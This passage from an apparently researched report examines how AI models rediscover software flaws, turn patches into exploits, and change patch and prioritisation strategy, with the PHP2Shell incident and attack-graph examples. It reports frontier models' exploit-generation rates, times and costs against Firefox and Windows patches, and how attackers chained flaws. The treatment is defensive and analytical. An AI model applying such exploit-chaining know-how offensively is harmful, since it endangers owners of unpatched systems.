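The best evidence against easy rediscovery also comes from C code. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested other models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, telling them which file to search. GPT-5.5 found two of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. But chains against phones and operating systems require this sort of flaw, and in the spring of 2026 the tested models missed most of them even with a large hint.

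All of these tests probably overstate how often rediscovery happens in practice, because every model is given the same code. Outside a test, a second party first has to choose to examine the same program, which is nearly certain for Linux or Chrome but much less certain for a water pump's control software.

### What rediscovery does to a chain

Suppose defenders have a chance *r* of finding and fixing any given link within a year. If the links are independent, a chain of *k* links survives the year with probability

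(1 − *r*)^*k*

| Chance of losing each link in a year | 1 link | 2 links | 4 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 89% | 79% | 56% |
| 12.7% | 87% | 76% | 58% | 26% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 41% | 11% |

A long chain therefore breaks early even when each of its flaws stays usable for years. If a single exploit lasts 6.9 years on average and links fail at a steady rate, a four-link chain loses its first link after about 1.7 years on average.

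The one-third figure for Samba does not belong in the table because it is the share of reported bugs that were reported more than once, over an unknown period, and leaves out flaws that nobody reported. The 12.7% is only a rough yearly rate because Herr and colleagues could rarely see what happened after a patch.

The formula also assumes that defenders find each link independently. If a single scan exposes either all four links or none, the chain survives as often as a single link does, which in the bottom row is 80% of the time instead of 41%. Chains whose links are all in the same software may be closer to this case.

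Spare flaws help the attacker more. With two interchangeable flaws for each of the four roles, the attacker loses a role only if defenders fix both. If each flaw has a 20% chance of being fixed within a year, the spares raise the chance of still having a complete chain after a year from 41% to 85%. The Coruna kit had this protection because it included several exploits for each role. But if the same model would find both flaws, defenders may fix the spare along with the original.

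Two parties may find the same minor weakness more often than the same serious one. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of flaws in its most serious category had a second finder, compared with 28.1% in the next category down and 25.8% in the one below that. So others might find a chain of minor weaknesses more easily. But their discovery breaks the chain only if it leads to a fix, and low-severity bugs often sit in a backlog.

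The survival figures also assume that owners install each fix, and the criminals who used Coruna relied on those who had not.

### Whether to keep AI-found flaws secret

People who find a flaw usually agree to an embargo, keeping it secret with the maintainers until a fix is ready. Stanley (2026), whose projects were receiving many AI-assisted reports, questioned this custom in an April mailing-list discussion titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily repeat an AI-assisted find, and to give up embargoes for such flaws. He also worried that companies might train their models on what users type, so a researcher who asked a model about a secret flaw could help the next user find it.

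In a reply that Lang quotes, Jacob Bachmeyer went further, saying that maintainers should treat AI-found flaws as already public. Torvalds took much the same view, arguing that a private list makes duplication worse because the people reporting flaws cannot see one another's reports. Another contributor to the discussion said the maintainers of three widely used programs that look up internet addresses held similar views.

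The assumption that a reported flaw is already public is too strong as a general rule. If a third of Samba's valid bugs have a second finder, two-thirds have no known one. Maintainers also hear only from second finders who chose to report the flaw. Duplicate reports show that an attacker could have found it too, but whether one has remains uncertain. Publishing the flaw before there is a fix removes that uncertainty, because every attacker can then read about it.

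Stanley asked whether shorter embargoes would help. If a flaw had a steady 30% chance of rediscovery over 90 days, cutting the embargo to a week would reduce that chance to about 3%. If duplicates tend to arrive on the same day, according to the kernel documentation, a shorter embargo helps less because much of the risk comes at the start. The case for dropping secrecy is therefore strongest for flaws that any current model finds on every run, and weakest for those that a restricted model needed a thousand attempts to find.

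Bagnall objected that language models also make it easier to work out an exploit from a published patch, so it had become more important for everyone affected to patch at the same time. He suspected that the right policy depends on how people install the software. His colleagues' workstations update small programs without anybody noticing, but some engineers at his company seem to spend all their working hours planning upgrades to its cloud systems. He wrote that Samba was muddling along more or less as before.

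## The race between patches and exploits

A patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, a technique researchers call patch diffing. A browser patch might alter a dozen lines out of several million, so it spares an attacker most of the search. The attacker still has to build an exploit, and many patching schedules assume that this takes weeks.

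### From report to installation

After someone reports a flaw, the maintainers write a fix and release a new version, which users then install. Attackers can start working on an exploit once they can see the fix, and when that happens depends on the software. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix becomes visible when developers add it to the code, often well before users can install it. Mozilla keeps the bug report private but can't hide the change to the code. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) looked at 18 Firefox fixes in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* and found a median wait of 19 days between the fix and the release.

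Windows is closed-source, so attackers normally see a fix only when Microsoft releases it, usually on the second Tuesday of the month. The race then depends on how quickly people install it. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues think this is probably faster than most. Industrial controls and medical devices often have to wait for a fixed maintenance window or for the manufacturer.

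### Eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how quickly models could turn patches into exploits. They chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates automatically, and the user only has to restart the browser.

All 18 patches were for the browser's JavaScript engine. The model received the change to the code, Mozilla's severity rating and two copies of the engine, one from before the fix and one from after. It had no internet access and did not see the bug report or the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the flaw. Its first task was to write a proof of concept that crashed the old copy but not the new one, which would show that it had found the right flaw.

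With three attempts per patch, Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 14 of the 18 patches. The first took about 12 minutes, and 13 were ready within 40 minutes. Opus 4.8 produced 11, and the older Opus 4.5 only two. In a separate test with 50 attempts per patch, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on one. An attacker with Mythos Preview could therefore count on getting a proof of concept on the first try for some of these patches.

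The models then had to turn their crashes into exploits that read a secret file from outside the engine's restrictions. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and had eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two. If an attacker had started when the first of these fixes became visible, the exploit would have been ready about 18 days before Mozilla released the patched browser.

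Those times are the fastest of three attempts, and each flaw was timed separately, so an attacker would have to work on all the patches at once to match them. As in Anthropic's earlier Firefox test, the exploits also ran without the browser's sandbox.

### Eight more for Windows

For Windows, the model had only compiled programs and a rough reconstruction of the source code, which is harder to follow than the original because most of the useful names are missing. Xiao and colleagues prepared these reconstructions beforehand, which took about two hours for the whole set. They chose 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Each could let someone with an ordinary account gain full control of the machine.

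Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 18 of the 21 flaws, and Opus 4.8 with 15. Mythos Preview's first proof of concept took 31 minutes, and all 18 were ready within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It also produced eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 produced none. In several attempts it could read and write the kernel's memory and had found out where things were, but it could not combine these abilities to take control of the machine.

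Anthropic calls the eight exploits full chains, but each starts from one assigned flaw, and the published account omits how many other flaws they use. In a longer chain, such an exploit could be the last step for an attacker who had already gained access another way.

Xiao and colleagues write that the model would have finished all eight before any device received the update on the Autopatch schedule. They conclude that "N-hour" would now be a better name than "N-day". That name reflects the time to build an exploit in a laboratory. A real attacker also has to find unpatched machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which the study measured.

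### Microsoft's forecasts

Microsoft publishes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. It had put 14 of the 21 in its two lowest categories, "Exploitation Less Likely" and "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14 but only five of the other seven, so a low rating did not indicate that a flaw would be harder for the model to trigger.

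This is weaker evidence against the ratings than it looks, because the ratings concern exploits, not crashes. A fairer test would compare how many complete exploits came from each category. Xiao and colleagues report only that at least one came from a flaw in the lowest category. This shows that a model can exploit a flaw Microsoft considered an unlikely target. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may need to recalibrate the ratings, which it based on what human researchers can do.

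### How quickly real attacks follow

Xiao and colleagues cite older cases to show how much time defenders used to have. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch in 2017. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in equipment that many companies use for remote access, took about two weeks to appear. When the security company Mandiant examined 25 N-days in 2020, 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

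The delay between a patch and the first known attack was already shrinking before models like Mythos Preview existed. Mandiant's average was five days for 2023. VulnCheck instead measures the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day the flaw's public record appeared. That share rose from about 24% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025.

Neither figure is the delay an owner should expect for a typical patch. Both leave out flaws that nobody attacked and depend on when somebody noticed the first attack, which may have been well after it happened. VulnCheck's share also includes zero-days, which attackers exploited without a patch to study, so a rise in it could mean that attackers found more flaws themselves, rather than read patches faster.

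### What faster patching gains

Faster exploits make faster patching more valuable, because owners are exposed for the whole time between the exploit and the patch. If an exploit takes an hour, cutting installation from a month to a week removes about three weeks of exposure, even though the exploit is ready before the patch is installed in both cases. The table shows how long an owner is exposed if attackers start work when the fix becomes visible.

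| Time until the owner installs the fix | Exposure if the exploit takes 30 days | Exposure if the exploit takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 days | 59.5 days |
| 30 days | None | 29.5 days |
| 11 days | None | 10.5 days |
| 2 days | None | 1.5 days |

An owner who cuts patching time from 30 days to 11 removes 19 days of exposure to an attacker who needs 12 hours to develop an exploit, but gains nothing against an attacker who needs 30 days.

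Mozilla has moved its smaller Firefox releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. A fix finished at a random point in a 30-day cycle waits an average of 15 days for the next release, compared with three and a half days in a weekly cycle. Even the shorter wait is much longer than Mythos Preview took to produce its first exploit.

### The backlog before the patch

None of this helps with flaws that maintainers have not fixed yet, and AI is finding those faster than people can deal with them. People reviewed the first of Anthropic's 29,000 candidate flaws at about 1,000 a month. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the scanning stopped.

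Review takes so long partly because models report too much. Cloudflare found that a model asked to find bugs will report some even when the code has none, and that doubtful findings vastly outnumbered solid ones. Code in C and C++ consistently produced more false alarms than code in memory-safe languages. Cloudflare now gives each finding to a second AI agent whose only job is to disprove it. Another agent then checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside, which Cloudflare considers the most important step. Mythos Preview made review easier because more of its findings came with a working proof.

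A confirmed flaw still needs someone to fix it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were unpatched, though many maintainers had only just received their reports. Garrity's count of fixes from Project Glasswing suggests that the share fixed was still small in the autumn, but the count is too narrow to give a reliable figure. The Firefox release with 271 fixes shows that a well-staffed project can work through hundreds of flaws quickly, but most open-source projects have far fewer staff than Mozilla.

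### Patches written by machines

AI could also write the patches. DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Unlike the 2016 contest, it used real open-source programs, though the organisers planted most of the flaws. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix the flaws without human help. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws in the final and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for flaws of this kind.

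The systems patched about four-fifths of the planted flaws they found, using models much weaker than those available in late 2026. For many ordinary flaws, writing a plausible patch is probably no longer the slowest step. It is harder to be sure that the patch does no damage. When Cloudflare let a model write patches for the company's code, a few of them fixed the original bug "while quietly breaking something else the code depended on". A patch can pass every test and still do this, because nobody has a test for everything that other software relies on.

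Testing also can't settle whether some fixes should be released. If the only complete fix would break thousands of other programs, somebody has to decide whether the added security justifies the breakage, and then answer to the people whose programs stop working.

### The two-hour target

More than one security team has told Cloudflare that it now aims to have a patch running within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare thinks this is a mistake. Regression tests check that a change has not broken anything that worked before, and a team whose tests take a day can meet a two-hour target only by skipping them. Cloudflare says the bugs teams ship this way tend to be worse than the ones they were trying to fix.

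It gives no figures for that claim, which can't be true of every flaw. A team should compare the risk of waiting with the risk of a bad patch. Suppose testing takes one day, there is a 0.1% chance of a successful attack during that day, and an attack would cost $1 million. Waiting then costs $1,000 on average. If skipping the tests adds a 2% chance of an outage that costs $100,000, skipping them costs $2,000 on average, so the team should test. But if attackers are already using the flaw and the chance of a successful attack is 2% a day, waiting costs $20,000 on average, and the team should install the patch at once and be ready to undo it.

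Neither a two-hour rule for every patch nor a fixed week of testing therefore makes much sense. Cloudflare would prefer to make the patch gap matter less, through the barriers described earlier between parts of a system and by being able to send a fix everywhere at once. But a bad patch sent that way would also reach every machine at once. Staged schedules like Autopatch's exist partly to catch such a patch while it is on only a few machines.

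### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, the owners of millions of websites had to make this choice in a single day. By some estimates, more than 70% of all websites use the programming language PHP. Two critical flaws in PHP, which the press called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

A security audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024 (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). PHP's security team could not agree on a fix, because each option risked breaking existing software, letting attackers overload servers, or forcing other developers to change a huge number of extensions. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code, so it did not seem urgent, and work on it stopped and restarted over many months. The PHP Foundation, the charity that supports the language, later called the delay "a structural failure"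 (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, the company behind the attack on Apple's memory tagging, reported both flaws. OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, also found them while auditing PHP. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes OpenAI's view that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did. For the older flaw, though, AI seems mainly to have shown how serious it was. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, says the bugs people found in 2024 had seemed impossible to exploit until Calif's team built working exploits with AI's help.

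The fix then became the foundation's top priority, but the release still took 71 days. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the project has only one full-time employee. Security funding had started to arrive by then. In May, the PHP Foundation (2026) had announced a grant for a team to improve the security of PHP and the software around it.

### A leak two days before the patch

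During those weeks the foundation privately gave the patch to large web hosts and software distributors so they could install it as soon as the flaws became public. Rumours began spreading on social media on 19 October. Calif had mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day but could not release the fix immediately, because developers were still packaging it. The foundation checked several of the supposed exploits that appeared online on 20 October and found none that worked.

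Early the next day Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-to-run software packages, released versions containing the fix before anyone else. The foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix while other PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of exploitation justified the decision, but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports are unreliable.

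However, someone may already have known about the flaws. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patch. Whittaker suggests that the attackers either stole details of the flaws or found them independently. Either way, owners without an early copy of the patch could not have installed it in time to stop that attempt.

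When the official patches came out on 21 October, many operators didn't know whether they ran PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day finding out, looking for the right package, and working out how to tell whether it had installed. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Anyone without a list of their own software would have struggled to meet a two-hour target.

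### What the attackers achieved

The wave of break-ins that many people expected within hours did not come. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of 26 October, decoy servers and sensors run by a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses. A researcher at Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on his own decoy, but he had deliberately configured it to make the attack easier. Palo Alto Networks withdrew an earlier statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said that after almost a week of the whole industry "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", there was still no reliable, indiscriminate exploitation.

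This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a model can turn a patch into an exploit within hours. The difference is probably that Anthropic's models had one fixed target to test against, while PHP servers differ in their versions, settings and memory layouts. Dozens of experts said most attackers would have to adapt the exploit to each kind of target. This variety slowed attackers for at least a few days, but it may not slow a skilled team for much longer. The head of Trail of Bits says his company has a private exploit that works on several standard configurations with address randomisation on.

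The most serious known attack came from people who did adapt their exploit. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes an investigation by the security company Dream, which suspects a Chinese group. The attackers started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet, then narrowed it to 240 targets by country and by the versions their exploit could handle. They broke into 24 of them, mostly on 23 and 24 October.

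The PHP flaws let the attackers run commands on a firewall but not control it fully, so they finished the chain with a flaw in the Linux kernel. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, they only left a way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and Dream thinks they probably still had access to the organisation's internal network. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, reports that 25 servers were compromised and that Palo Alto Networks, which made the firewalls, confirmed the attacks.

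Dream found that the attackers had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The published accounts do not make clear how much of the work the models did. However, the attackers did chain freshly patched flaws with another flaw in a real attack, two to three days after the patch.

An owner who spent a day testing the patch before installing it would still have been ahead of most of these attacks, if a patch was available for their equipment. An owner on the Autopatch schedule would often have been too late. US federal agencies had until 29 October to patch, five days after most of the firewalls had been compromised. So at least in this campaign, patching within two hours instead of two days mattered much less than patching within two days instead of eight.

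On 30 October, Whittaker concluded that the coordinated release had worked and that everyone had been lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle that question, because it may be the result of owners patching or disconnecting their servers in time.

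The repair was also incomplete. In November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another PHP flaw that reopened the same route under certain conditions. Haste seems an unlikely cause, because the developers had been working on the problem on and off for two years and the leak shortened their schedule by only a day.

Many systems will never get the October patch. The PHP project no longer updates versions older than 8.2, and a VirusTotal scan found that at least 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP use those versions. Only 85,000 were running the latest releases from just before the emergency, although some servers hide their version number. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch.

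## Which weaknesses to fix first

Everyone agreed on what to fix during the PHP emergency, but on an ordinary day a large organisation has thousands of known flaws on its machines and time to fix only some of them. It usually ranks them using a severity score, a forecast of attacks, a list of flaws that attackers have already used, or a set of questions that combines these. All four methods start from individual flaws, so they tend to put minor flaws near the bottom of the list even when attackers could use them as part of a chain.

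### Severity scores

The most common score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The current version, 4.0, dates from November 2023. An analyst scores a flaw by answering fixed questions about it, such as whether an attacker can use it over a network, whether they need an account first, and how much damage they can do.

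The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns the system, turned about 15 million possible sets of answers into 101 possible scores. FIRST sorted the sets into 270 groups, asked experts which of two groups was worse, and ranked the groups by the method used for chess players.

The result is a base score, which FIRST says nobody should use alone to judge risk. Each organisation is supposed to adjust it for its own network and for known attacks, but software makers usually publish only the base score.

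FIRST offers only an optional procedure for scoring chains. Suppose one flaw gives full control of a machine, but only to somebody with an account, and another lets an outsider run code there with little effect. An analyst can score the pair as a single flaw that combines the outsider's easy access with full control. This works well only after somebody has noticed that the two flaws connect.

Otherwise, the scoring rules tend to give low scores to flaws that are links in a chain. Analysts count only the harm they are confident an attacker can do. In one of FIRST's examples, a web server reveals the administrator's password to a stranger. The analyst counts the password's exposure but not what the stranger might do with it, because nobody has shown that there is anywhere to log in. A flaw also gets a lower score if the attacker must first defeat address randomisation, even though a second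 flaw may let the attacker do so.

The complexity measure in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification (2023) also excludes how long an attack takes and how many attempts it needs. That part of the score therefore stays the same even if an agent makes each attempt a hundred times cheaper.

Many flaws now get less independent scrutiny. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to try to analyse every entry in its national vulnerability database and add its own severity score. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since 15 April 2026 NIST has analysed only priority entries (NIST, 2026). It also no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter has supplied one. Minor weaknesses in obscure software are probably the most likely to go without independent analysis.

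### Forecasts and past attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses data such as published exploit code to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a public flaw in the next 30 days. A score of 90.5% at the 95th percentile means that a flaw has a 90.5% chance of exploitation in that period, higher than 95% of other flaws (GitHub, 2024). Most flaws have very little chance of exploitation, so a flaw can rank in a high percentile and still be unlikely to be exploited.

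Version 5 of EPSS came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 published flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a test where the previous version scored 0.514, a random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect forecast would score 1. The company helped create EPSS and sells services based on it, so it was testing its own product.

EPSS estimates how likely each flaw is to be exploited, scoring each one separately. A low-rated flaw's score can rise if someone notices attackers using it in a chain, but the model was trained on attacks that mostly predate cheap automated chaining, so it may underrate flaws that became useful only when agents got better at combining them. EPSS also doesn't score a company's own configuration mistakes, which have no public record.

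The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) when it has evidence that attackers have used the flaw, and sets a deadline for federal agencies to fix it. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026. The catalogue is growing faster. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, compared with its figure of 224 for 2025.

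KEV has a clear advantage for chains because it lists flaws that attackers have used, regardless of severity. SANS Internet Storm Center gives the example of a flaw with a severity score of 6.5 that ransomware gangs are chaining, which is more dangerous in practice than an unexploited 9.8 in obscure software. KEV would list only the 6.5. But the list can't help anyone else until someone has been attacked and the attack has been detected.

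### Decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a short series of questions. In the version from CISA (2022), an analyst asks whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how much harm it could do to essential work and public well-being. The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

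There are 36 combinations of answers. Only four lead to "Act", and all four require attacks to have started already.

SSVC's question about automation partly accounts for chains. One effective barrier, such as a login, is enough for a "no". But if another unpatched flaw easily gives attackers a guest account, the login no longer counts as a barrier and the answer can become "yes". CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)* describes a similar case, in which a second flaw lets attackers automatically find machines they could not otherwise scan.

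Changing the answer on automation from "no" to "yes" has a limited effect on priority. For an unexploited flaw that gives partial control of a vital system, it raises the decision from "Track" to "Attend". If the system is of low or medium importance, the decision stays at "Track".

Automated persistence should also change some of the other answers. CISA allows a "no" on the grounds that an attacker may need human direction for each target, or that address randomisation may frustrate the exploit. It also counts control as only partial if an attacker is unlikely to gain total control in a reasonable number of attempts. Both judgements depend on how long an attacker can keep trying, so an organisation could keep the tree but needs to revisit its old answers.

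### The US rules of 2026

In June, CISA put a simpler version of these questions into a binding order for civilian federal agencies, *BOD 26-04* (2026). The order sets a separate deadline for each combination of answers to four questions: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attacker gains total control.

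According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), agencies have three days to fix a KEV flaw that gives total control, and must also check whether somebody has already broken in. They have 14 days for most other KEV flaws and 60 for some lower-risk flaws, and can leave a flaw with four "no" answers until the system's next major upgrade. Agencies must meet the full timetable from 7 December 2026. Companies that supply approved cloud services to the government must adopt matching rules by the same date, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves those services.

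Agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports. CISA also ended its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities on 28 September, according to *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026).

The new rules are a sensible way to prioritize single flaws when time is scarce, but they work less well against chains of flaws. Under the rules, a flaw can wait for the next upgrade if it is on an internal machine, has not been exploited, is hard to exploit automatically and gives only partial control. Many of the flaws an attacker would want after getting past the first barrier meet those conditions.

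CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every flaw, which saves a great deal of work because each agency has to answer only the one about exposure. But CISA can't determine centrally whether a second flaw removes a barrier to exploiting the first, because that depends on what else is on the particular machine.

### How much an organisation can fix

Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, though nobody knows exactly how many they have ever used. KEV lists about 0.6% of the flaws that EPSS covers. The random-guess score of 0.025 suggests a share of around 2.5%, assuming that guessing scores the same as the proportion of exploited flaws, as is usual for this kind of test. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reported evidence that about 12,000 flaws, or roughly 4%, were exploited every month. All these figures leave out undetected attacks, which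 may include many of the best chains.

Organisations can't fix most of their flaws quickly either. Splunk's *What is EPSS?* puts the share they fix at 5–20%, which people in the field usually give as a monthly rate. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 open flaws, in the same mix as the public record, and can fix 1,000 a month. The table shows how long it would take to fix the flaws each rule selects if no new ones arrived.

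| What the organisation decides to fix | Number of flaws | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 10 months |
| Everything rated 7.0 or higher | More than 5,000 | More than 5 months |
| Everything attackers exploit, if it could identify them | 250 to 400 | 8 to 12 days |
| Everything in KEV | About 60 | 2 days |

The second row uses Empirical Security's estimate that more than half of published flaws score at least 7.0. The third row shows why forecasts are attractive. Defenders have enough capacity to fix the flaws that matter, but nobody has a complete list of them.

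Real organisations do much worse than the last row. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days to do so. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to the work involved, because one fix may need a restart on thousands of machines or a maintenance window that comes once a quarter.

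CISA studied one large agency and found that 1% of its vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, still expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

Treating every minor weakness as urgent doesn't increase the number of flaws an organisation can fix, even though a model can chain minor weaknesses together, as one did with the low-rated bugs in Cloudflare's backlog. If the organisation above fixed its 10,000 flaws in random order, a flaw under active attack would wait five months on average, compared with days if the organisation fixed such flaws first.

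Fixing flaws at random also wouldn't do much to break chains. Fixing a random 10% of flaws has a 34% chance of breaking a given four-link chain. If the attacker has two interchangeable flaws for each link, the chance falls to about 4%, because the defender has to fix both flaws for the same link. The same effort breaks every chain if it fixes all the flaws that can serve as one of the links.

### Mapping the chains

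To find such a role, defenders can draw an attack graph, a map of how flaws connect. Each point is something an attacker might gain, such as an account on the mail server or knowledge of a program's memory layout. Each arrow is a step from one gain to another, labelled with the flaw that makes it possible. The map starts at the open internet and ends at whatever the defender wants to protect. Software can draw it from a list of known flaws, a record of which machines can communicate, and rules for what an attacker needs to exploit each flaw and what they gain by doing so.

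Each route an attacker can take from start to finish is a chain of flaws. The defender wants to block every chain with the fewest fixes. If the chains are the sets of flaws *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₘ, the defender needs the smallest set *F* that contains at least one flaw from each *C*ᵢ.

A computer can quickly solve a simple version of this problem, even on a large map. In that version, each step requires only one earlier gain and each fix removes only one arrow, so the problem is the same as finding the narrowest point in a network of pipes. Real networks are more complicated because one patch can remove the same flaw from a hundred machines, and some steps need two things at once, such as a flaw that overwrites memory and a leak that shows where to write.

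Either complication makes the general problem NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Checking every possible set of fixes is impractical, since 40 flaws allow about a trillion sets.

The simplest approximate method is to fix the flaw that appears in the most unbroken chains, then repeat until every chain is broken. With *m* chains, this takes at most 1 + ln(*m*) times the smallest possible number of fixes. For 1,000 chains, that limit is about eight times the minimum, but the method usually does much better.

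The map can also become too big. If there are 50 things an attacker might have or lack, there are more than a quadrillion possible combinations. Mapping software usually avoids this by assuming that an attacker never loses anything they have gained. It can then list each gain once and ignore the order. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker working on a copy, but on a live network a defender may notice the intruder and take away an account the intruder has gained.

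Keeping the map correct is a larger practical difficulty. A new firewall rule or a forgotten test machine can open a route that the map doesn't show.

### Six flaws and two fixes

Suppose a server has six known flaws, and its owner has time to fix two this month. The owner wants to stop outsiders from taking full control of it.

| Flaw | What it gives an attacker | Severity | Chains that use it |
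|---|---|---|---|
| A | Overwrites memory in the mail program | 8.8 | 1 |
| B | Overwrites memory in the document viewer | 8.6 | 2 |
| C | Overwrites memory in the image converter | 8.1 | 3 |
| D | Reveals any program's memory layout | 3.3 | 1 and 2 |
| E | Escapes the sandbox | 5.5 | 2 and 3 |
| F | Gives full control through a database program that is switched off | 9.8 | None |

The mail program has address randomisation but no sandbox, so chain 1 needs A and D. The image converter has a sandbox but is too old for address randomisation, so chain 3 needs C and E. The document viewer has both protections, so chain 2 needs B, D and E.

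| Fixes | Reason for choosing them | Chains that still work |
|---|---|---|
| F and A | Highest severity | 2 and 3 |
| A and B | Highest severity among programs that run | 3 |
| D and E | Several chains share them | None |

If the owner fixes the two most severe flaws, two of the three chains still work. If the owner ignores the program that is switched off when choosing the two, one chain still works. The owner should fix the two flaws with the lowest scores, because that blocks all three chains.

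Two other pairs would also work, A with E and C with D. If the server holds sensitive mail, A and E may well be the best choice, since A would expose the mail even without the rest of its chain. Scoring each link by the damage its whole chain can do would not have helped the owner choose, because A, B, C, D and E would all have received the same score and the owner had time to fix only two.

The owner knows about only six flaws. An attacker may have found a seventh, and the three pairs differ in how well they protect against it.

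| Fixes | If the attacker has a new flaw in one of the three programs | If the attacker has a new way to learn memory layouts | If the attacker has a new sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | All chains stay blocked | Chain 1 works again | Chain 3 works again |
| A and E | Chain 1 can work again | All chains stay blocked | Chains 2 and 3 work again |
| C and D | Chain 3 can work again | Chains 1 and 2 work again | All chains stay blocked |

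Each pair of fixes protects against only one kind of new flaw. Fixing D and E is safest if the owner expects new flaws mostly in programs that open files from strangers, while fixing A and E is better if leaks are plentiful. An attack graph cannot show unknown flaws, but the owner can use it to count how many new flaws an attacker would need after each set of fixes. Here, the attacker would need one in every case. If the owner fixes D and E, putting the mail program and the image converter behind both protections would raise that number to two.

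An example this small makes the method look better than it is, because the owner knows exactly which flaws connect. On a real system, most of the work is finding out which ones do.

### Ranking by what an attacker can reach

Few organisations will map every chain, but most can ask whether an attacker can reach a flaw at all. Cloudflare's AI agents already check this, and for a flaw in shared code they check each program that uses it separately. FIRST's scoring rules also account for reachability, so a flaw in a library scores zero for a program that never calls the faulty part.

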